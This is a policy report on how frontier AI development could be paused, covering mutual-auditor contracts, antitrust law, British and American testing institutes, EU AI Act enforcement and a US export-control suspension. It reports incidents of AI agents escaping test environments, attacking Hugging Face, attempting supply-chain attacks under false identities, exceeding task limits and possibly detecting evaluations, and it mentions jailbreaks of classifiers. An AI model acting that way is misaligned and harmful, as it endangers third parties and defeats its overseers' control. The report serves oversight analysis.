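In the mutual-auditor version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor. The contract allows the auditor to test all the developer's frontier models and to tell its other clients when one fails. The developer promises to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that a competitor's has, and to wait for the auditor's permission before restarting. A developer whose model fails therefore cannot hide the result or choose when its rivals hear of it. Under a pausing agreement, it could at least delay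 the news, because it has to notify the others itself.

Contracts would give such an auditor the authority to make its clients pause. It would gather and judge the evidence, order the pause and check that companies had complied. It would apply the same tests and thresholds to every client, so its results would be comparable. Alaga and Schuett considered this version close to the "sweet spot" between what would be good for society and what companies might accept.

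The auditor would be weakest at enforcement. It could see some of what happened inside a company, but if the company kept training, the auditor could only sue. Damages for breach of contract usually compensate the party that sues for its losses, and the auditor would have lost very little. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests penalties tied to revenue and large enough to make a breach prohibitively expensive. It also suggests that cloud-computing providers could write pauses into their terms of service and cut off a company that broke one, although this would not stop a developer that owned its data centres.

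The auditor would have its own reasons to hesitate before calling a pause. A false alarm could cost its clients billions of dollars, and they might sue for their losses unless their contracts prevented it. If the clients also paid the auditor's fees, it would have a motive to keep them happy.

Developers might not want to give one organisation so much power. The paper therefore considers a variation in which each developer picks its own auditor, and all developers must pause if any auditor reports a failure. More auditors might catch more kinds of danger, but they would have to agree on what counts as failing. The paper also describes the risk that a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. The opposite problem, auditors offering lenient tests to win clients, seems at least as likely.

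In 2023 there were few candidates for the job. Alaga and Schuett thought that only ARC Evals could do it. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) listed six outside evaluators, but only the RAND Corporation included biological risks among its stated subjects. The paper proposed an international consortium of evaluators and AI developers that would coordinate testing and produce standards. The consortium could also help coordinate the response to a failed evaluation, so it could be the body that triggers a pause. But the developers would be members of the body that organised their tests, whereas they would only be clients of a mutual auditor.

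### An example: a failed biological-weapons test

Suppose developers A, B and C all use the same auditor. A is training a model that fails a safety test because it can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus. B already sells a model of similar ability, and C is 30 days from finishing one.

A stops its training run, isolates the model and starts looking for the cause. C must stop its run too. B may have nothing in training, but it must restrict access to the model it sells, so it loses revenue from the first day. All three can keep selling models that are clearly different, such as a small model that only transcribes speech.

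B and C will ask whether their models are "similar" to A's. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria, but they leave the definition to later research and do not say who should apply it. The auditor is the obvious choice because it has access to all three models. It could also give B's and C's models the test that A's failed. A clear result would probably settle the question for B, but it would be less conclusive for C because a partly trained model might pass now and fail once finished.

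Now suppose C claims that its model is different because C removed most virology from the training data, and keeps training while the auditor considers the claim. The auditor rejects it after 30 days, but C has finished training by then. When the pause ends on day 90, C's model is ready for its final tests. Had C stopped on day 0, it would still have 30 days of training to do. If each of those days is worth $10 million to C, the delay has earned it $300 million, and a fixed penalty of $200 million would not have deterred it. C might also escape the penalty by arguing that it disputed the order in good faith. The delay also defeats part of the purpose of the pause, because C now has a possibly dangerous model that somebody could steal.

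The contract could avoid this by requiring C to stop as soon as it receives notice and dispute the notice afterwards, much as airlines had to obey the FAA's emergency order before they could challenge it in court. C would then have to pause even when the auditor was wrong, which is another reason for it not to sign. A short deadline for deciding whether models are similar would limit how long a mistaken pause lasts.

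### How US antitrust law would treat a joint pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead applies Section 1 to each of the proposal's four versions, and he develops the argument in a 2026 article.

A court would first need to find an agreement. Voluntary pausing is therefore fairly safe, since a company that decides for itself to stop has agreed to nothing, even if its rivals then do the same. However, a lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 may test how much companies can say in public before their separate decisions look like a joint one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that subscribers to the companies' chatbots allege that the companies made an illegal deal, largely on the day Amodei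 published his call for a slowdown and the leaders of the other three endorsed it. The subscribers also cite the July statement by AI company employees. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

If the companies did agree, the legality of their agreement would depend on what kind it was. When competitors agree to limit output, courts normally hold the agreement illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for it. A pausing agreement could easily be treated this way, since rivals would be promising one another not to develop or sell certain products. For most other agreements, courts apply the *rule of reason* and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. They sometimes apply it to limits on output too, if the arrangement is unfamiliar or if the product could not exist without some cooperation, as with the rules of a sports league.

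A safety argument might not help the companies much under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an AI pause, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers have to advise it before any court has ruled, and if they are wrong, the company could owe private plaintiffs three times their losses.

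He also notes that in any voluntary scheme, the commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that make a pause credible to the participants would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

An independent auditor lowers the antitrust risk without removing it. Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they are not antitrust experts, imagined that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the problem. Felstead calls the mutual-auditor version only "more defensible" than a direct agreement. An independent auditor with objective tests would give the companies an argument for being judged under the rule of reason, but one company's failed test would still stop another's sales. Alaga and Schuett also expected developers to sign only if their main competitors did, and contracts that depend on one another in this way look rather like a single agreement. The antitrust argument is strongest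 if the tests leave nothing to the auditor's judgement, yet Alaga and Schuett thought that whoever decided when to resume would need some discretion.

The effect of government supervision depends on its form. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance, or the department could review a particular scheme in advance and say how it might respond. Neither would stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act among Congress's options. Under that act, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason and damages can be limited to actual losses, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output. The amendment would permit temporary pauses in response to specific dangers, under a transparent process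 open to review.

A statute would largely solve the antitrust problem, because obeying a legal order is not a conspiracy. Supporters of a joint pause therefore have a strong reason to seek legislation even if every developer would be willing to stop voluntarily.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for an exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called the request "moat-digging" and suspects the companies want protection from competition. Mondaq's legal commentary *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

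Kanter is probably right about much of the scheme, including joint testing and warnings about dangerous capabilities, but the pause itself is harder to defend. Stanley Woodward, the current head of the division, pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyber threats. According to the commentary, that statement does not necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

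### Objections and replies

Alaga and Schuett anticipated most of the objections to their scheme. The most serious is that they never say how bad a test result must be to trigger a pause. They want a high threshold because pausing is disruptive, but they also want to avoid missing a dangerous model, and they leave the balance to further research. That is reasonable for an early proposal, but no developer could sign the contract until someone set the threshold.

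The tests were also immature. In 2023 the authors knew of ready-to-use evaluations only for power-seeking behaviour, so the biological test in the example above could not have been used until somebody built it. Developers might also train their models to pass the tests. To counter this, the authors suggest keeping some test questions secret and using long evaluations in which people take part. A company could also submit one version of a model and release another, and the authors note that the GPT-4 that outsiders tested differed from the one OpenAI released. An auditor could check for this by comparing the two versions' answers to secret questions.

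A developer can also avoid failing a test by not running it. *Coordinated Pausing* predicts that some companies will do this, and proposes protection for whistleblowers and investigative powers for an outside body. It also argues that the scheme gives companies that want to avoid pauses an incentive to invest in safety and share what they learn with their rivals.

The argument about sharing is persuasive, since a rival's failure would stop everyone. The effect on a company's own caution is less clear. A company that had to pause alone after a failure would fall behind. If everyone pauses, it loses less ground, so it has less reason to hide a bad result but also less reason to prevent one. A shared auditor addresses concealment more directly by running the tests itself, provided it knows about every model.

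Companies could also misuse a pause. A leading developer might trigger one dishonestly to hold back its competitors, though the authors hope transparent testing and whistleblowers would discourage this. Developers might also keep improving their training methods while their large runs were paused, and make a sudden leap when the pause ended. The authors would restrict that research too, although they concede that some safety techniques also make models more capable.

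"Coordinated Pausing" gave three replies to the worry that China would catch up: pauses would be short, export controls limited Chinese companies' access to chips, and those companies had weaker incentives to build frontier models. The last reply is less convincing now that American developers regard Chinese companies as their main rivals outside the reach of US law.

### What companies and lawmakers have taken up

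No group of frontier developers appears to have adopted the whole scheme by early December 2026. Developers have made the most progress on testing and sharing information. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own evaluations on the other's public models, and the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement, though Felstead found few public details of how it works. The agreement is voluntary and much weaker than the pausing commitment that Alaga and Schuett wanted as a condition of membership.

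Companies have also paused individually. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from a test environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. This pause resembles the scheme's second step, although it followed an accident rather than a failed evaluation. No rule required OpenAI's competitors to pause too.

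Anthropic has come closest to endorsing a coordinated pause. In an essay that Felstead discusses, it said it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also acknowledged that no existing institution has both the power and the expertise to rule a model too dangerous. Amodei later proposed that organisations such as METR should have lasting, employee-like access to AI companies. An evaluator with that access at several developers could get the information a mutual auditor needs, but it would still need contracts or a statute to make its findings binding.

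Anthropic's draft federal bill would give outside evaluators a legal role but would not create a joint pause. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that registered evaluators would review each developer and report certain imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent, and serious enough to cause over $1 billion of damage or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. In the example, the judge could stop A's model, but B and C could continue until the department had made a case against their models.

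## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Alaga and Schuett wanted one auditor to test every developer's models in the same way. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, already employ people who could do much of this work. Both bodies test leading models for dangerous abilities, often before release. They don't sell AI, but they have no power to order a developer to stop.

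### Legal basis, money and access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot make companies share their models, and that only legislation would change this. The government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to AISI, and it has kept recruiting leading specialists although companies pay more.

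Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to models through voluntary agreements with companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It publishes many of its results, including ones that embarrass those companies or itself, but it remains part of the government. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that after an accident during AISI's own tests in July, the institute declined interviews and the government did not make its staff available. Its leaders are also close to ministers. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, the new vice-chair, would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

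The Biden administration created the American body within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and also called it an AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it has since become CAISSI. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) lists voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta. The tests focus on national-security risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). CAISSI has $10 million a year, much less than the £27 million that AISI and its partners have raised for a single programme of research grants. CAISSI no longer publishes its research, so the public might never learn of an alarming result.

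### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set out how the US government would test new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, based on classified tests, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. NIST has only a consulting role. The order does not mention CAISI, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought officials might build on CAISI's evaluations.

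Developers can still release a model labelled "covered". The label leads only to early government access and to talks about which partners should get the model first. The order expressly states that this section does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a White House post that rejected oversight of AI models as "government overreach".

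In practice, the US government has been less hands-off. It used export law, not any power of its testing centre, to suspend Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the summer. In September, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. AISI regained access after 17 days.

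The companies seem to have complied with a request, much as Chubu Electric did when Japan's prime minister asked it to close the Hamaoka nuclear plant. The US government may therefore be able to delay some releases just by asking. But the White House made that decision, and nothing suggests that CAISI could have made or prevented it.

### One evaluation from access to report

AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how far an institute can act on a worrying result. Before the model's public release, AISI gave it a simulated security task with the filters that normally block hacking turned off. AISI then counted how often the model went outside the task's limits to carry out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's programs rely on.

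Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

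The main weakness of the test is that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently. This concern is realistic because in April an AI agent in one of AISI's sealed test environments identified which organisation was running the test. Researchers read the records of Astra's runs and concluded only that it was "possible" Astra would attempt the same actions outside a simulation.

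OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In its system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI judged Astra "better aligned" than Sol, meaning more likely to behave as its developer intended. OpenAI based this partly on a simulation of its own employees' coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or about one in 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, or about one in 740. Socket adds that the system card already included the British finding.

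Both comparisons could be correct, because Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary office work and worse when someone gives it a hacking task with the filters off. OpenAI decided which result mattered more for release. AISI published its own report on 28 September, 25 days after the release. It recommended monitoring the model and running it in a sealed environment where necessary.

British ministers could do little more than ask developers to act. In a speech on 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan asked them not to release systems whose risks they could not control. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the measures he announced contained "no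 new regulatory power" and no obligation on developers.

### The accident in July and the December result

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven AI models try to break into them, in 122 runs altogether. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used false identities to deceive the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

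Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That figure can't be treated as a general rate because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. Some instructions also contained mistakes that made the task look impossible without going outside it. A developer facing a costly pause would raise both points and would have a good case.

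The agents' misconduct began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on the 28th, when its security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving its systems. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and halted related evaluations. It also told the affected parties, tightened its controls on internet access and asked METR for an independent review. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. AISI could stop only its own testing. It could ask Anthropic to help investigate Mythos 5, but could not make the company stop using the model or training a successor.

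By December, AISI had a clearer result but still no way to act on it. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra, which customers had been using since September, also succeeded in every run it completed.

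This does not show that the models could break into any well-defended company. AISI had again turned off the filters, and nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, a model reached a level of ability that AISI had not expected that year, and no rule required anyone to act as a result. The government responded by advising potential victims. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency, told organisations to fix weaknesses within hours and disconnect old systems they could not protect, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

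### Could either institute be a neutral trigger?

Staff at both institutes can find problems that developers have missed. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and found two previously unknown security flaws. Its experts first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

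Government staff can also work with secret information. Judging whether a model's hacking ability is dangerous requires knowing how good the country's defences are and what its enemies can already do. The National Cyber Security Centre helped AISI check the security design of Zero Energy, and the NSA can compare models with classified tests. A private evaluator would usually have neither advantage, and it may depend on AI companies for resources. METR, for example, accepts computing credits from developers whose models it tests, according to Hatheway.

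An institute with nothing to sell may still not be neutral. AISI belongs to the department that promotes Britain's technology industry, a conflict of interest like that of Japan's old nuclear regulator. CAISI described itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Governments can also change what an institute works on. Both have removed "safety" from their institute's name, and Hatheway notes that industry sources considered CAISI "sidelined" after its reorganisation. Governments are entitled to change their priorities, but a developer asked to stop a billion-dollar project would want to know that the rules would still apply after the next election.

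Foreign developers would have even less reason to trust either body. The June order calls for American "global AI dominance", so a Chinese company would suspect any pause that Washington declared. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and reported that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. The institutes can therefore test some foreign models without an agreement, but testing a downloaded copy gives them no influence over the company that made it.

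Britain is somewhat better placed because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an "honest broker" on technical questions. But AISI depends on American companies and, since September, on the American government too. Anthropic told AISI that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan said he was confident of being able to test the latest models, but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology could not assume any arrangement was permanent.

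### Would the power to stop a model end voluntary access?

At present a developer risks little by letting an institute test its model. The developer gets free expert advice and better relations with a government, and it can ignore an unwelcome result. If the institute could order a pause, each test could lead to enormous losses for the developer.

If early testing is worth $20 million to a developer and a pause would cost it $600 million, volunteering for the test makes sense only when the chance of a pause is below 1 in 30. A developer that suspects its model is dangerous will put the chance higher. The companies with the most worrying models would therefore be the first to withdraw, and the institute would mostly see models that were unlikely to fail.

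Even if a separate agency ordered the pauses, developers would still have a reason to refuse voluntary tests, because they would expect that agency to see the results. Compulsory testing would solve this problem. If no company could release a model without a test, refusing one would delay the release indefinitely, which would harm the company more than most pauses. For a pause on training, the law would also have to require tests before or during the training run.

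Forcing developers to take part might make the tests worse. AISI got its most revealing results from models with their filters off, and the institutes and developers now exchange much more information than test scores. A company that saw the institute as an opponent could supply only what the law required. Parliament or Congress could require more, but would struggle to keep up with tests that change every few months.

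There is some evidence that American developers would keep cooperating. US agencies were reviewing new models in September, even though every developer knew after the summer that showing a model to the government could delay its release. The developers may have judged that refusing would annoy the White House and hurt them more than a delay would.

A British power to order a pause would be much weaker than an American one. Parliament could require AISI's approval before anyone sold a model in Britain, but an American developer could still release the model everywhere else first and keep training in the United States whatever AISI decided. Britain could make the developer pause only with the American government's help or under a contract the developer had already signed.

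## The European Union's scientific panel and AI Office

Nobody has to act on an alarming result from Britain's AISI, whereas the European Union has attached its outside experts to a regulator. A scientific panel of 60 specialists can formally warn the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI developers, about a particular model. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, keep it off the EU market. The panel and the AI Office both work under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models, the versatile kind behind chatbots and AI agents, on 2 August 2026.

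### How the panel sends a warning

The Act calls the panel's formal warning a *qualified alert*. Under *Article 90*, the panel may send one if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for carrying "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a model is presumed to meet those conditions if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, and the Commission can add other models. An alert on the second ground is mainly about how the model is classified, and it can lead to extra duties for the company, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, even if no one has shown that the model is dangerous.

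Suspicion is a low standard of proof, closer to the one China applied when it grounded the 737 MAX than to the FAA's. AISI's finding in December that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended simulated network might well be enough to justify suspicion.

An alert must give a contact at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Members can start preparing one at any time, but sending it requires a simple majority of the whole panel, or 31 of its 60 members, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's working rules. The AI Office pays members only for tasks it has requested, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative are apparently not paid for it.

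The panel also depends on the Commission for confidential evidence. To ask the AI Office for a company's internal documents, a rapporteur (the member leading a task) needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office can refuse. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may see the documents, so as many as 57 members could vote on an alert without having read the most important evidence for it. This protects trade secrets, but it makes an alert based on confidential documents much harder to pass than one based on public test results.

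Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It can ask the panel for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it. If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation requires it to give reasons for refusing a request for documents, but not for closing an alert. Nor does the regulation expressly require anyone to publish alerts, so the public might never learn that a majority of the panel had warned that a model was dangerous.

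In this report's terms, then, a qualified alert is an advisory finding that the regulator must consider.

### What the Commission can order

The Commission usually starts by requesting information. Under Article 91, it can require a company to produce documents and other information showing that the company complies with the Act. Each request includes a deadline and a warning of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Investigators can also interview employees, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

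If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92, and it may appoint panel members to run the tests. The strongest powers are in Article 93, which lets the Commission require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

An alert is not enough to stop a model, and it is not a required step either, because the Commission can ask questions without one. This gives the Commission flexibility, but developers cannot know in advance which finding would lead to a halt, as they could with a fixed trigger.

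A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with more than €500 million in turnover, 3% is the larger figure, equal to about 11 days of revenue.

Suppose a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, all from one model, and the Commission orders it to withdraw that model. Each month off the market costs the developer about 1.7% of its annual turnover. After roughly 55 days, the lost revenue exceeds the maximum fine. The Commission could presumably fine the company again if it kept selling, and open defiance would drive away customers. But a single fine would not reliably enforce a pause of several months, even though the Commission would have little trouble detecting a breach.

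### The experts and their independence

The European Commission called for applicants in June 2025 and announced the panel's 60 members a year later in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. The panel should have one to three members from each country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), provided suitable candidates apply. Nationals of those countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats.

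The European Commission's November list of members included 11 people from elsewhere, among them two Americans and one Chinese national. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair and Nicolas Moës, from Belgium, as vice-chair. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, is a member. Most of the others work at universities.

During their term, panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including interests of close relatives. The Commission publishes these declarations, and the AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

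The ban does not cover past jobs, so it does not exclude Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. It also does not say whether it applies when a member's employer, rather than the member, has a contract with a developer. That matters because the people who know frontier models best often work for evaluators that test the models in cooperation with their developers. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reports that the Commission hired one such evaluator, METR, to help its regulators notice signs that models were evading human oversight. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon.

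The panel's independence from the Commission is less clear. The Commission chooses the members and formally appoints the chair, and two of its services, one of them the AI Office, provide the secretariat. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, is the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The panel also has a member named Alessandro Abate, presumably the same man. If so, he advises the office that decides what to do with the panel's alerts. That could make the panel look less like an outside check, though it is not a conflict of interest involving a company.

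### What has happened since the powers took effect

So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. At the end of July, The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the two companies had told the Commission about their models' summer break-ins before the public knew. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq, one set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they included some of the leading developers. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

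On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control. It then helped write a second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the questions covered every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the AI Office had sent specific questions about the incidents on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That was almost four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture, partly because companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases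 from the press. Virkkunen described investigations as a possible later step, although some newspapers called the questions themselves an investigation.

No qualified alert, official model evaluation or order restricting a model seems to have become public by early December. The panel first met in person on 23 November and was still discussing the scope of its initial work.

The slow start is partly excusable because the powers were new and the AI Office had only just added 38 staff. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that urged the Commission to use its powers early, had predicted that the first three to six months, four of which have now passed, would probably set the tone for years. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), she said that regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait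 for a major incident.

### Could several orders add up to a general pause?

Each order concerns one provider's model, but the panel's regulation does not prevent the panel from sending several alerts on the same day or the AI Office from acting on them together.

Suppose the panel learns that models from three companies can all hack into well-protected hospital networks. It sends three alerts, and two weeks later the AI Office opens three cases. The first company answers the AI Office's questions quickly, and testers confirm the danger. The second submits an incomplete answer. The third claims the version it sells has filters that block hacking, so the AI Office has to test the filters too. By the time the Commission is ready to restrict the third model, the first company's model may have been off the market for weeks while rivals took its customers.

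The Commission could wait and issue all three orders together, but the first model would stay on sale in the meantime. It could also try to justify a single halt by citing a danger common to all three models, such as hospitals' inability to repair their systems in time, much as Salazar cited the shortage of clean-up ships. It would still have to apply that reason to each model, and each company could challenge its order in the EU courts. A company whose model had passed its tests would have much the same complaint as the owners of the rigs that passed inspection after Deepwater Horizon.

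The pause would also end unevenly, because the Commission would judge each company's fixes separately and one model might return months before another. The AI Act has no procedure for declaring or lifting an industry-wide pause.

If the Commission had strong evidence against every model, it could therefore impose something like a general pause on release in Europe by issuing simultaneous orders, but this would be a poor way to stop companies quickly.

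### Models that are not on the market

A pause on training or internal use would be even harder, because some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But a Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission would not apply the rules while a company was testing a model. The Act would apply if the model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened in the Hugging Face attack.

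On that reading the Commission could punish a company for an escape but could not order it to stop training beforehand. This is a serious gap if the danger is a model that escapes during testing, or one that helps build a more capable successor inside the company. The courts may find even the official's reading too broad, and could decide that an escaped model is not a product on the market.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, takes the broader view that the Act may cover models a company never releases. She points out that a research model used only inside OpenAI had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. If the courts agreed with her, the Commission might be able to restrict the internal use of such models, including for AI research. The Commission would still need to find out about them, and Virkkunen's complaint about learning of incidents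 from the press suggests this would be difficult.

### What a developer could do by leaving

A developer could also respond to an order by withdrawing the model from Europe. To a European customer, this would look the same as a restriction. In either case, the company could carry on as before in America, as it could under a British order.

The EU may have more influence than this implies over how companies build or test models, but the case is much weaker for a pause. At a conference in September, Moës described how European and Californian rules push multinational companies to adapt their models worldwide. Training is so expensive that companies prefer one model that meets the strictest standard to a separate model for each market, according to El Cronista's *UN*. But under a European pause, a company could keep its model out of Europe without training a second one.

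A company that left the European market would lose its revenue there and might still be subject to the Act. Under the official's reading, the Act would apply if one of the company's unreleased or withdrawn models broke into European computers, although the Commission might find it harder to collect a fine from a company that no longer did business in Europe.

A Commission order against every frontier model would also hurt European businesses, which would lose access much as they did in June, when Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) reported that the cutoff made European governments nervous about their dependence on American technology. An order would probably anger the American government too. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different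 law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

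## The US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two released models about a day after a warning reached the White House, much faster than the European Commission could have acted. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use.

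Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that use it for defence. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests connected with hacking. A *jailbreak* is a method of getting past such safeguards, and a good enough one would turn Fable 5 into something like Mythos 5.

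### From a warning to a shutdown

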